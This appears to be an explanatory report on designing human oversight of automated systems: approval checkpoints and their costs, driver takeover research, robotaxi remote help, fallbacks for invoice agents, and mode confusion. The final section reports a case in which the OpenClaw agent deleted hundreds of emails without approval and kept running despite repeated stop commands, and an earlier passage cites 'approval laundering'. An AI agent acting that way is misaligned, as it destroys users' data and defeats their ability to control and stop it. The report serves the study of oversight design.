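Several systems now let an agent pause for a person's response. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, lets the user approve, deny or modify an agent's request for permission. If the user denies it, the agent receives a message saying so and can take the refusal into account when choosing its next step. SemaClaw handles the agent's questions, which ask for information, separately from requests for permission. The session stays intact during both kinds of pause, however long the user takes to answer.

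Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets a person step in through user confirmation or "return of control". With user confirmation, the person answers yes or no to a proposed action. With return of control, the service sends the proposed action and its details to the company's application, where a person can change the details or add context before anything runs. A clerk reviewing an invoice, for example, could correct the amount and release the payment without sending the whole job back. LangChain, a toolkit for developers, similarly lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

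If the clerk edits the amount, the agent's earlier match to the purchase order is no longer valid, so the system should run the match again. The payment that goes out must also be the one she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", which shows that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. A payment system can guard against this by locking the supplier, account and amount when the clerk approves them, and cancelling the approval if any of these change.

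### Whether a check is worth its cost

A simple test helps decide which stops to keep. A check before a step is worth its cost when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it at this point, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of drafted payments contain an error, the clerk catches 70% of errors, and a wrong payment costs the company £2,000. Each check takes ten minutes of her time, which costs £4. Each check therefore saves an average of £28 (0.02 × 0.7 × £2,000), seven times its cost.

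After account coding, fixing an error later costs only £15. With the same error and catch rates, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × £15 = £0.21. Even a perfect reviewer would save only £0.30 per invoice, so ordinary review isn't justified there and a monthly sample is enough.

The designer can also calculate how wrong her estimates would have to be before the check stopped being worthwhile. If the other figures hold, the payment check breaks even when the error rate falls to about 1 in 350, or when the clerk catches only 10% of errors. Such a low catch rate is more plausible than it may seem. In He and colleagues' experiment, only 3% to 21% of the people who could not edit a flawed plan said they distrusted it. Trusting a plan is different from checking a payment, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will notice errors.

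### Checks along a chain of steps

The test applies to one step at a time. In a long job, the designer also has to decide how far the agent should run between checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for errors that only waste time. The user spends time confirming at each check. If something looks wrong, she inspects the steps since the last check until she finds the first error, then tells the agent how to fix it and waits while it redoes the work from there.

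For each possible gap between checks, the model adds the time to confirm to the expected time to find and repair an error, weighting each step by the chance that the first error occurs there. It then works backwards from the end of the job to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. Checks are closer together when the agent makes more errors or its work takes longer to redo.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The jobs had 8 to 16 steps. For the schedule, the researchers assumed that the agent would get each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of finishing a job without an error. Jobs took 265 seconds on average with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less, and 81% of participants preferred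 the scheduled checks.

Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where the saving was about 29%. The saving was about 2% for errors in the middle, and for late ones the extra checks made the job 4.5% slower. This favours a stop soon after the agent has interpreted the request, much like the funding applicant's profile. The average saving would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and most intermediate checks only add time when an agent rarely makes mistakes.

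The model also assumes that a user who checks will find the error. In an earlier study of eight people by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Minimising time also gives no reason to place a checkpoint before a quick but expensive action, such as a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

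### Weak points of the cost test

Companies seldom know the error rate, p. Reviewers miss some errors, so a sample in which they find none is weaker evidence than it looks. If the clerk catches 70% of errors, he or she would have to check about 1,500 payments and find nothing wrong before the company could be 95% confident that p was below the break-even point of 1 in 350. A new agent will not have that record, so the company should keep the payment check.

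L is often even harder to estimate. An average of £2,000 may combine hundreds of small overpayments with one fraud of £400,000, and an average calculated before such a fraud happened would leave it out. For losses the company could not absorb, requiring a person's approval every time is safer than relying on an average.

The catch rate, q, depends on the kind of error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, some of which involved failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. For those failures, q is zero however careful the clerk is. Participants' confidence in *Looks Fine to Me* stayed flat across tasks even though the share of defects they detected varied substantially, so confidence is little help in estimating q.

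Errors may also occur in batches. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent assigns the next 200 invoices to the wrong budget. Correcting them at £15 each costs £3,000. If each new layout has a 2% chance of causing this, checking the first invoice is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × £3,000 = £42. Checking the first budget code after a layout change is therefore well worth the money, even though checking every code was not.

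Reviewers' misses can be correlated too. If a second clerk checked each payment and independently caught 70% of what the first had missed, her work would be worth 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 × £2,000 = £8.40 per payment, about twice its cost. If both clerks read the same faulty summary, the second may catch nothing more. Giving her different evidence, such as the supplier file, would be better.

The test leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they change or block correct work, as some plan editors did in He and colleagues' alarm task. A check can also pass the test while missing most errors. If the clerk who has just over a minute for each of 400 payments a day catches only 20% of errors, each check is still worth £8 and costs about 50p. But more than six wrong payments a day get through, at a cost of nearly £13,000. Ten-minute checks with a 70% catch rate would need more than eight clerks, but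 would reduce the total daily cost of errors and reviews to about £6,400. The company should compare total costs instead of choosing the first check that passes.

Finally, the catch rate q falls as reviewers are given more checks, so a needless check can weaken a useful one. If also reviewing budget codes reduced the clerk's catch rate on payments from 70% to 60%, the company would lose another 0.02 × 0.1 × £2,000 = £4 per invoice. That is as much as the payment check costs, and it doesn't include the time she spends on the codes.

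## Takeover time and fallback when the system asks for help mid-task

A clerk who approves payments at a checkpoint knows when she will be needed, but a system may ask for help mid-task while the person it needs is watching a film or eating lunch. The designer has to decide how long the system can wait for that person and what it should do if nobody responds.

Level 3 cars, which cannot pause while they wait, are the hardest case and the one that researchers have measured most thoroughly.

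### The steps of a Level 3 takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 95 km/h while the driver watches a film. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings the system relies on.

The system first has to detect the problem and then issue a takeover request, typically a sound and a message on the display. The driver looks up, puts down anything she is holding, and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She switches the system off by steering, braking or pressing a button. She now has control but may not know what is in the next lane or why the request came, so she still has to check her mirrors, work out what is happening and choose what to do.

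Steadying the car can take longer than all the earlier steps together. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, cites earlier research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to steady the car after resuming control.

Researchers measure three things in this sequence. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver acts on the controls, which many experiments define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget runs from the request until the system can no longer cope. Takeover quality is how well the person then drives, for example how sharply she brakes and how close she comes to other vehicles. A driver can take over well within the time budget and still do it badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within two seconds and swerving into an occupied lane.

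### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, yielding 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

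Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone. These comparisons are good evidence of cause and effect, but each drew on only 4 to 17 experiments. They then looked for correlations across all the experiments. This used far more data, but the effects of different factors can be confused. For instance, experiments in more realistic simulators tended to have older participants. Finally, they built a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant and allows for some experiments producing slower times overall.

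Drivers took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent, according to all three methods. In the direct comparisons, a longer time budget added an average of 1.35 seconds to takeover time. Drivers with time to spare may use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time is not necessarily a bad sign, and designers cannot treat the average as a fixed limit on how fast people can respond.

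Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time in the direct comparisons, and the other two methods also showed a delay. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently.

People took over about a second faster the second time than the first. The overall average therefore probably understates how long ordinary drivers take, because most of the experiments tested the same people several times, whereas a car owner may go months between requests. Age had no consistent effect.

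The statistical model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds in its baseline case, an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, in which the driver is looking at a screen with her hands free and no other traffic affects her decision. Because the model uses the logarithm of takeover time, the effects of these factors multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26 and having to consider other traffic by 1.20, so a driver facing both would take about 3.25 seconds.

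A carmaker can't determine from these results how much time is safe, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed average times, but crashes are more likely to involve the slowest drivers, such as someone who has fallen asleep. Groups with longer average times also had more variation, which gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers might be, but the averages left out people who never responded.

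Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators carry no physical danger, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. The analysis measured how quickly drivers responded, not how well. In some experiments, drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering.

### What drivers do in a real car

*Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) describes an experiment with 36 drivers on a German test track. The car appeared to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but a hidden driver in the back controlled it, as in the San Francisco study of Level 2 and Level 4 modes.

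Each participant made three trips, one watching a nature film, one typing a summary of a text and one playing Tetris. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front sped up, the simulated jam cleared and the car requested a takeover. Drivers took an average of 7.0 seconds to press the button to take control after the film, 6.8 after typing and 5.7 after Tetris.

Shi and Bengler expected takeover times to be shortest after Tetris because, like driving, it requires people to track moving objects and respond to them. Their earlier meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, had found that takeovers took longer after activities that differed from driving, occupied the hands or blocked the view of the road. A one-second advantage on a test track is not a good reason to encourage drivers to play Tetris.

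The slow responses matter more. Of the 94 takeovers with a recorded time, eight took more than ten seconds, and the longest took 14.6 seconds. Five of the 36 drivers exceeded ten seconds at least once. The drivers were alert, had practised the procedure that day, and knew that a request would come.

These times are longer than those in most other experiments, partly because the situation did not seem urgent and partly because of which action ended the measurement. Shi and Bengler list studies in real vehicles with average times from about 1 second, measured to the first movement of the wheel, to about 6 seconds, measured to a button press. A company comparing two systems would have to check that both times were measured to the same action.

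On the last trip, the vehicle in front moved aside after the takeover to reveal an inflatable car in the lane. One participant would have hit it if the hidden driver had not intervened. Another, who had been typing with the seat pushed back, put the laptop away and took control in 6.2 seconds. That takeover time alone would not indicate a problem, but the participant could not reach the accelerator, steered around the obstacle with one hand while pulling the seat forward with the other, and never looked in the side mirrors.

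Of the 28 drivers whose videos were clear enough to analyse, 13 either did at least one safety-relevant thing after taking over that they should have done beforehand, such as moving the seat or switching off the interior light, or failed to look at the next lane while avoiding the obstacle.

### How much time to give

If drivers vary this much, a time budget needs a margin. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and express the budget as a sum:

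time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to act after regaining control. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose suggested time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Ten of them reported takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds and left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice as long as the takeover.

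That is a useful rough guide, but the experiments had different aims and each tested only a few budgets. In eight of the 11, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The experiments are better evidence that short budgets are inadequate than that any particular budget is enough.

One experiment in the review, by Wu and colleagues, tested four budgets at 60 km/h and suggested the longest:

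| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.1 s | 11.9 s |

Drivers used some of the extra time before taking over, but most of it was left for what came next.

Liang and colleagues suggest that results follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse. A driver who gets a request long before anything seems wrong may take it for a false alarm. The researchers propose this curve as a starting point for research and have not fitted it to data, so it does not show where the peak lies. Preferences also differ, and in one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

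Pampel and colleagues tested a much longer transfer. In a simulator, 16 drivers left a motorway traffic jam after either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, and could not take control until the notice period ended. In the first minute of manual driving, they averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one. Because the traffic had cleared, Pampel and colleagues interpret the faster acceleration as a sign that drivers were better prepared.

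The evidence for this is fairly thin. Speed is an indirect measure of awareness, and the difference in speed had nearly disappeared by the end of the minute. The researchers found no significant difference in how drivers visually scanned the road. Oddly, drivers who had not been playing a game beforehand took up to 25 seconds to steady their lane keeping after the short notice, while those who had been playing showed no initial instability. The experiment supports giving longer notice when possible, but it is too small to show how much longer.

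Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. For example, if a camera detected that the driver was looking at a laptop, the system could issue its request earlier. This would work well for a motorway exit, which is predictable miles in advance. It would help less in sudden heavy rain, when the system cannot issue the request any earlier. Slowing down may then be the only way to get more time.

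### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the approval of cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads without driver input. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". It can follow a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. While active, the system must handle every situation, including its own failures. It must also operate equipment the driver will need, such as wipers and lights. When it issues the demand, built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving, though a phone can still distract the driver.

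If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which is meant to make the situation as safe as possible and can bring the car to a stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, and Shi and Bengler compared their drivers with this limit. A severe failure can also trigger the manoeuvre.

The table shows how far a car travels in various times if it does not slow down.

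| Speed | 2.7 s (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 10 s (regulation) | 14.6 s (slowest in Shi and Bengler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 244 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 386 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 528 m |

A car travelling at 130 km/h would have to detect a problem 361 m ahead to give the driver ten seconds' notice without slowing down. A map is enough for an exit, but for a patch of road with no markings, the car needs long-range sensors, a warning from another source or the ability to keep driving safely after it reaches the patch.

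The system therefore cannot leave sudden obstacles to the driver. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in ten seconds, but it can stop in about 130 m by braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop. The regulation requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. In many of the simulator experiments, by contrast, drivers had a few seconds to avoid crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Those experiments show what people do under pressure, but a car that met the regulation should not leave that situation to them.

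The fallback also carries risks. The stopping places listed in the regulation include the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's current lane. Stopping in the current lane is mostly a nuisance in a traffic jam, but on a fast motorway, drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. Raising the speed limit for Level 3 therefore requires better places to stop as well as better sensors.

### Why carmakers are pulling back from Level 3

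Two makers, Mercedes-Benz (S-Class and EQS) and BMW (7 Series), sold Level 3 cars at the start of 2026, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes has since shelved its Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and BMW has dropped its system from the updated 7 Series. Buyers in Europe therefore appear to have no new Level 3 model available in late 2026, apart from any remaining stock.

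BMW gave two commercial reasons, limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Its system cost €6,000 and worked only at up to 60 km/h, on motorways with physically separated lanes. S&P Global (2026) adds that customers were disappointed that the system regularly deactivated. That complaint is about the handoff point as much as the price, because a driver who pays to watch a film in traffic gets little from the system if she has to take over whenever the jam clears.

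TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) goes further, arguing that BMW had managed the handover problem rather than solved it. This is an analyst's opinion, and low demand alone could explain the decision. But the two explanations are connected, because one way to manage the problem is to restrict the system to slow traffic, which also makes it less useful.

Mercedes has turned to MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can drive from door to door while the driver watches. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that early access in the United States starts in selected California cities in December 2026. King (2026) praises how drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations in the review *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. Such a system never has to call on someone whose attention is elsewhere, but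 sharing the controls can make it unclear who is driving.

Other companies are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen received a permit in October 2026 to test it in Hefei, China, and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Mercedes has not abandoned Level 3 either. Its representatives told WardsAuto that it was developing a system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), as well as a driverless Level 4 system.

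### Asking for an answer instead of a driver

A driverless robotaxi cannot hand control to someone at the wheel, so Waymo's cars send questions to remote staff. Waymo's 2024 description of this service, called fleet response, gives the example of a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and asks which lane is closed. A worker looks at the camera views and answers. Staff can also suggest a path, but the car's software decides whether to follow it and controls the driving throughout.

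This gives the worker much less to do, because she doesn't have to find the pedals, steady a moving car or react within seconds. She still has to understand the scene well enough to answer, and a wrong answer can mislead the car. If she answers late, the car can usually wait, although it may be blocking a street.

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a surge of these requests created a backlog, according to Waymo. Some answers came late, and the stopped cars added to congestion. Waymo said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, and that it would give them information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

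Because the surge had a single cause, average workload is a poor guide to staffing. Suppose 70 workers support 2,000 cars, roughly what DSHR's Blog estimated for Waymo, and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 33 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait.

Suppose a power cut makes every car request help after each five minutes of driving. The cars would send up to 400 requests a minute, far more than the staff can answer, and a queue would build until each car spent about nine minutes stopped for every five it drove. Doubling the staff would cut each stop to about two minutes. Removing the queue would take about 180 workers, and no company would keep that many on duty for work that normally needs about 17. These request rates are invented, but they show why Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests.

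### Time limits and fallbacks for AI agents

An AI agent can hand a whole job to a person, or ask a question and carry on once it has the answer. Answering a question is usually easier for the person, provided the agent has identified the right one. In both cases, the designer should set a time limit for each kind of request and decide in advance what the agent will do if nobody responds.

The table does this for three requests that the invoice agent might make.

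| Request | Time budget | While waiting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's bank details have changed. Are the new ones genuine? | Until the day before payment is due | Hold this payment and process other invoices | Keep holding it, alert a manager and accept a late fee |
| Should the company pay today to get a 2% discount? | Three hours, until the bank's cut-off time | Keep the draft ready | Let the discount lapse |
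| The bank connection failed halfway through a payment run. What should happen to the rest? | 15 minutes | Send nothing more and record which payments the bank has confirmed | Leave the rest unpaid and call the person on duty |

The budget has to reflect how long people take to respond, including the time before they notice the request. This can take longer for the clerk, who may be in a meeting, than for a driver who is already in the car. The company can log response times and plan for the slow ones. Suppose half of all requests get an answer within ten minutes, but one in 20 takes more than four hours. An agent that asks three hours before a deadline will miss it at least one time in 20.

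The obvious remedy is to ask earlier, which is much easier in an office than in a car. The agent can check bank details when an invoice arrives instead of on the day payment is due. Predictable timing may also help. In the driving experiments, people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Half a second doesn't matter to a clerk, but asking routine questions at fixed times, such as 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., would let her finish other work first. The company could then reserve interruptions for requests that can't wait. Marking every request as urgent might produce faster but less careful answers, as sometimes happened with drivers.

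If no one responds in the time allowed, the agent should do whatever is easiest to correct later. For a payment, this means not sending it, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions when supervisors are unreachable. If the system instead treated no response as approval, a fraudulent payment could go through while the clerk was on holiday.

Stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts partway through a payroll run may leave 60 employees paid and 60 unpaid, and restarting from the beginning could pay the first 60 twice. The designer needs to make stopping safe before the run begins, for example by giving every payment a unique reference so that the bank rejects duplicates. If a job has no safe place to stop, the agent should not start until someone has confirmed that they will be available for the whole run.

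Before the agent acts on a late answer, it should check that the facts behind the question still hold. If the clerk approves a payment two days after the request, for example, the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice in the meantime.

Finally, the company has to plan for many requests at once. Suppose the service that supplies exchange rates fails and the agent escalates 300 foreign invoices. At five minutes each, they would take the clerk 25 hours. Because they all have the same cause, the system should group them and ask her once whether to wait for the service to recover or use yesterday's rates. Grouping is only safe when the requests share a cause. If 300 invoices had changed bank accounts, the clerk would need to check each one separately, and the company might need to report suspected fraud to the police.

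For requests that cannot be grouped, the time budget limits how long the queue can get. If every request has a three-hour budget, a clerk who answers 12 an hour can clear 36 in time, and the 37th will be late unless someone else helps. At that point, the agent should stop taking on work likely to produce more requests, and the system should alert a second person.

The company can test these arrangements before launch by leaving some requests for help unanswered in a trial system. It should do this at the worst moments, such as halfway through a payroll run, and then check whether someone arriving the next morning can tell which payments went out and safely finish the rest.

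## Making clear who is in control

Someone who finds a payroll run half finished needs to know whether the agent has stopped for good, is waiting for her, or will continue by itself in ten minutes. If she guesses wrong, she and the agent may both pay the same employees, or some employees may not get paid at all. A mode is a setting that determines what a system does by itself and what it leaves to a person. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and therefore about who is doing what.

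### Mode confusion in the cockpit

The idea comes largely from aviation. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) draws on studies of airline pilots. Each new autopilot mode gives pilots another option, but also something else to learn and keep track of. Simple machines change mode only when someone operates a switch, but a flight computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. A pilot can therefore end up in the wrong mode without touching anything.

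Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, and the US National Transportation Safety Board described the sequence of events in its accident report (2014). The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the autopilot was set to a higher altitude. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which pilots rely on to hold the speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it stopped controlling the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below its target and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers.

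The crash involved three errors that call for different remedies. The pilot did not know that pulling back the levers would change the mode. Nobody noticed the change when it happened. From then on, the pilot was wrong about the current mode and expected the autothrottle to control the speed. Simpler controls or better training might have prevented the mistake with the levers, and a more noticeable alert might have drawn attention to the change. The display already showed the name of the current mode, but this was not enough.

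### Sixteen drivers in a car with three modes

Drivers get far less training than airline pilots, and cars now have several modes too. For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people in a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. In Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car, and a second hidden researcher operated the display.

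Before setting off, participants heard what each mode did, much as a buyer would when collecting a new car. Drivers started Level 2 with a button on the steering wheel and ended it with the same button, the brake or a long press on the accelerator. Level 3 was available only when the car offered it, on four stretches in each direction that added up to about eight minutes. Drivers started and ended it by holding down two buttons at once. When Level 3 ended, the car always returned to manual driving, even if Level 2 had been on before.

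The drive took about 45 minutes. All the participants regularly used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the car in front, but they still made a range of errors.

| What happened | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 4 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2, or nearly | 11 | 5 |
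| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after leaving Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The article's text attributes the 19 attempts to start Level 3 to four drivers, but its table gives 15. Four is more likely, because Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the same drives in *Mind Over Matter* and found only five people who took any wrong or uncalled-for action of this kind.

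The three drivers who switched off Level 2 had pressed a pedal without realizing it would do that. After a while they noticed that Level 2 was off, but they could not work out why, and they kept switching it off. The people who tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place also repeated their error, because the car did not indicate why Level 3 was unavailable.

Confusion after leaving Level 3 was rarer but potentially more dangerous. All three cases happened at the driver's first takeover request. Two of the drivers had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used earlier. A driver who thinks Level 2 is holding her speed when the car is in manual is in much the same position as the Asiana pilot.

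Some rows in the table are not clear evidence of confusion. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is harmless and may simply mean the driver did not trust the car. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, apparently to test the steering. In the other nine, Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the driver had mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, forgotten the instructions or carried over a habit from Level 3.

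### What people expect when they intervene

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, about how a driver's actions affect the driving mode. Respondents imagined pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator in partial automation (Level 2) and conditional automation (Level 3). For Level 3 only, they also imagined receiving a takeover request. For each case, they chose whether the driver or the car would then mainly handle the steering, speed and distance. The table gives the share who chose the driver.

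| What happens | Steering, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 | Speed, Level 2 | Speed, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 77% | 52% | 87% | 83% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 94% | 85% | 46% | 43% |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 44% | 41% | 86% | 82% |
| Car requests a takeover | – | over 90% | – | over 90% |

Most people assumed that using a control gave them back the part of the driving it governs, but they disagreed about the rest. After turning the wheel, they split about evenly on whether they or the car would control the speed. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so many who were wrong probably felt sure.

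More than 99% of participants would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention in Level 2 automation. In Level 3, the share was 60% after pressing the accelerator, 66% after braking and 77% after turning the wheel. Even after a takeover request, when the car hands over the driving, it was 95%, so about one participant in 20 would not keep their hands on the wheel.

Kim and colleagues then compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. In all nine, adaptive cruise control switches off when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. In none does it switch off when the driver turns the wheel, although about half the respondents thought it would. When the driver presses the accelerator, cars from about half the brands keep controlling speed and distance, so someone who has learned how one car responds can be wrong about the next.

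People answered about imagined situations, and only about half had ever used adaptive cruise control. The word "mainly" is also imprecise when applied to steering in a car whose lane keeping only nudges the wheel. These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't explain the disagreement about speed, where all nine cars do the same thing.

The survey also asked how people would take control after a request, and respondents could choose several answers. The most popular answer, at 73%, was putting their hands on the wheel, while only 34% would press a button. In the Gothenburg car, drivers had to press the buttons, but two of them responded to a request by moving their hands on the wheel because they thought the car had detected that they were holding it wrongly.

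### What drivers believe before they set off

For *Who's in charge?* (2020), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues interviewed the 20 drivers from the San Francisco study of Level 2 and Level 4 modes. Despite the briefing, only two had correctly judged who was responsible in each mode. Most felt responsible in both, and for Level 4 the most common reason was that they were sitting in the driver's seat.

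It is safer for drivers to wrongly feel responsible while the car is driving than to wrongly rely on the car. But some drivers also thought the Level 2 steering was so good that they did not need to intervene. Many overlooked the icon for holding the wheel until a warning sounded.

Some owners don't know which driver-assistance systems their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, according to a catalogue of standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% said they didn't have adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said they didn't have lane keeping. The survey covered only cars with both systems, so it couldn't detect the opposite mistake of believing a car has a system it lacks, which seems more dangerous.

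Owners who were right and confident often said that they had used the system before, that the car gave clear feedback, or that a dealer had explained the system. Those who were wrong or unsure often lacked information or had never tried the system. Mohammad and colleagues suggest guiding owners through their first use, at the dealership or in the car, but have not tested this.

Better displays may achieve less than designers hope. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi and colleagues had each participant in Gothenburg drive one way with a display from an earlier study and the other way with a redesigned one meant to make the driver's role more explicit. They counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the old display and 15 with the new one. The difference is too small, and the participants too few, to show that the redesign made things worse, but it didn't solve the problem.

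Twenty-four of the 25 cases were traced to drivers who did not understand what each system was for. Other errors came from drivers' experience with their own cars or from things they had read. One driver tried to use Level 3 in the city because an article said such systems worked there, even though the briefing had limited it to highways.

### Agents with several permission modes

AI agents also have modes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes the permission settings of two coding agents. Claude Code has an automatic mode and rules that allow particular actions, deny them or require the user's approval. Codex combines approval modes with fixed policies and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach on the computer.

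The driving studies suggest which mistakes users of such agents are likely to make. Suppose the invoice agent has a mode in which it asks before every payment and another in which it pays by itself within set limits. The table lists four ordinary actions whose effects the clerk could easily misjudge.

| What the clerk does | What she may assume | What may happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from "pay within limits" to "ask before paying" | Every payment will now wait for her | A run that started earlier finishes under the old setting |
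| Corrects the amount on one invoice | The agent will carry on with the others | The agent pauses the whole batch until she restarts it |
| Presses stop | All work ends | The agent drops the current job and starts the next one in the queue |
| Closes the window | The agent stops | The agent carries on in the background |

Correcting an invoice is a partial interruption, like turning the wheel. The clerk takes over one part of the job, and the designer has to decide what happens to the rest. Either answer in the table could be sensible, but the survey suggests that if the screen doesn't show which one applies, half of the clerks may guess wrong and feel sure they are right.

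A driver supervises only the vehicle she is sitting in, so these driving studies have no close equivalent to background runs. The clerk may have three runs going at once, including one that a colleague scheduled last month with different permissions. If the screen shows only the mode of the window she has open, she can read it correctly and still be wrong about the payments that another run is sending.

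### An agent that was told to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

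The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and killed the processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

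Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

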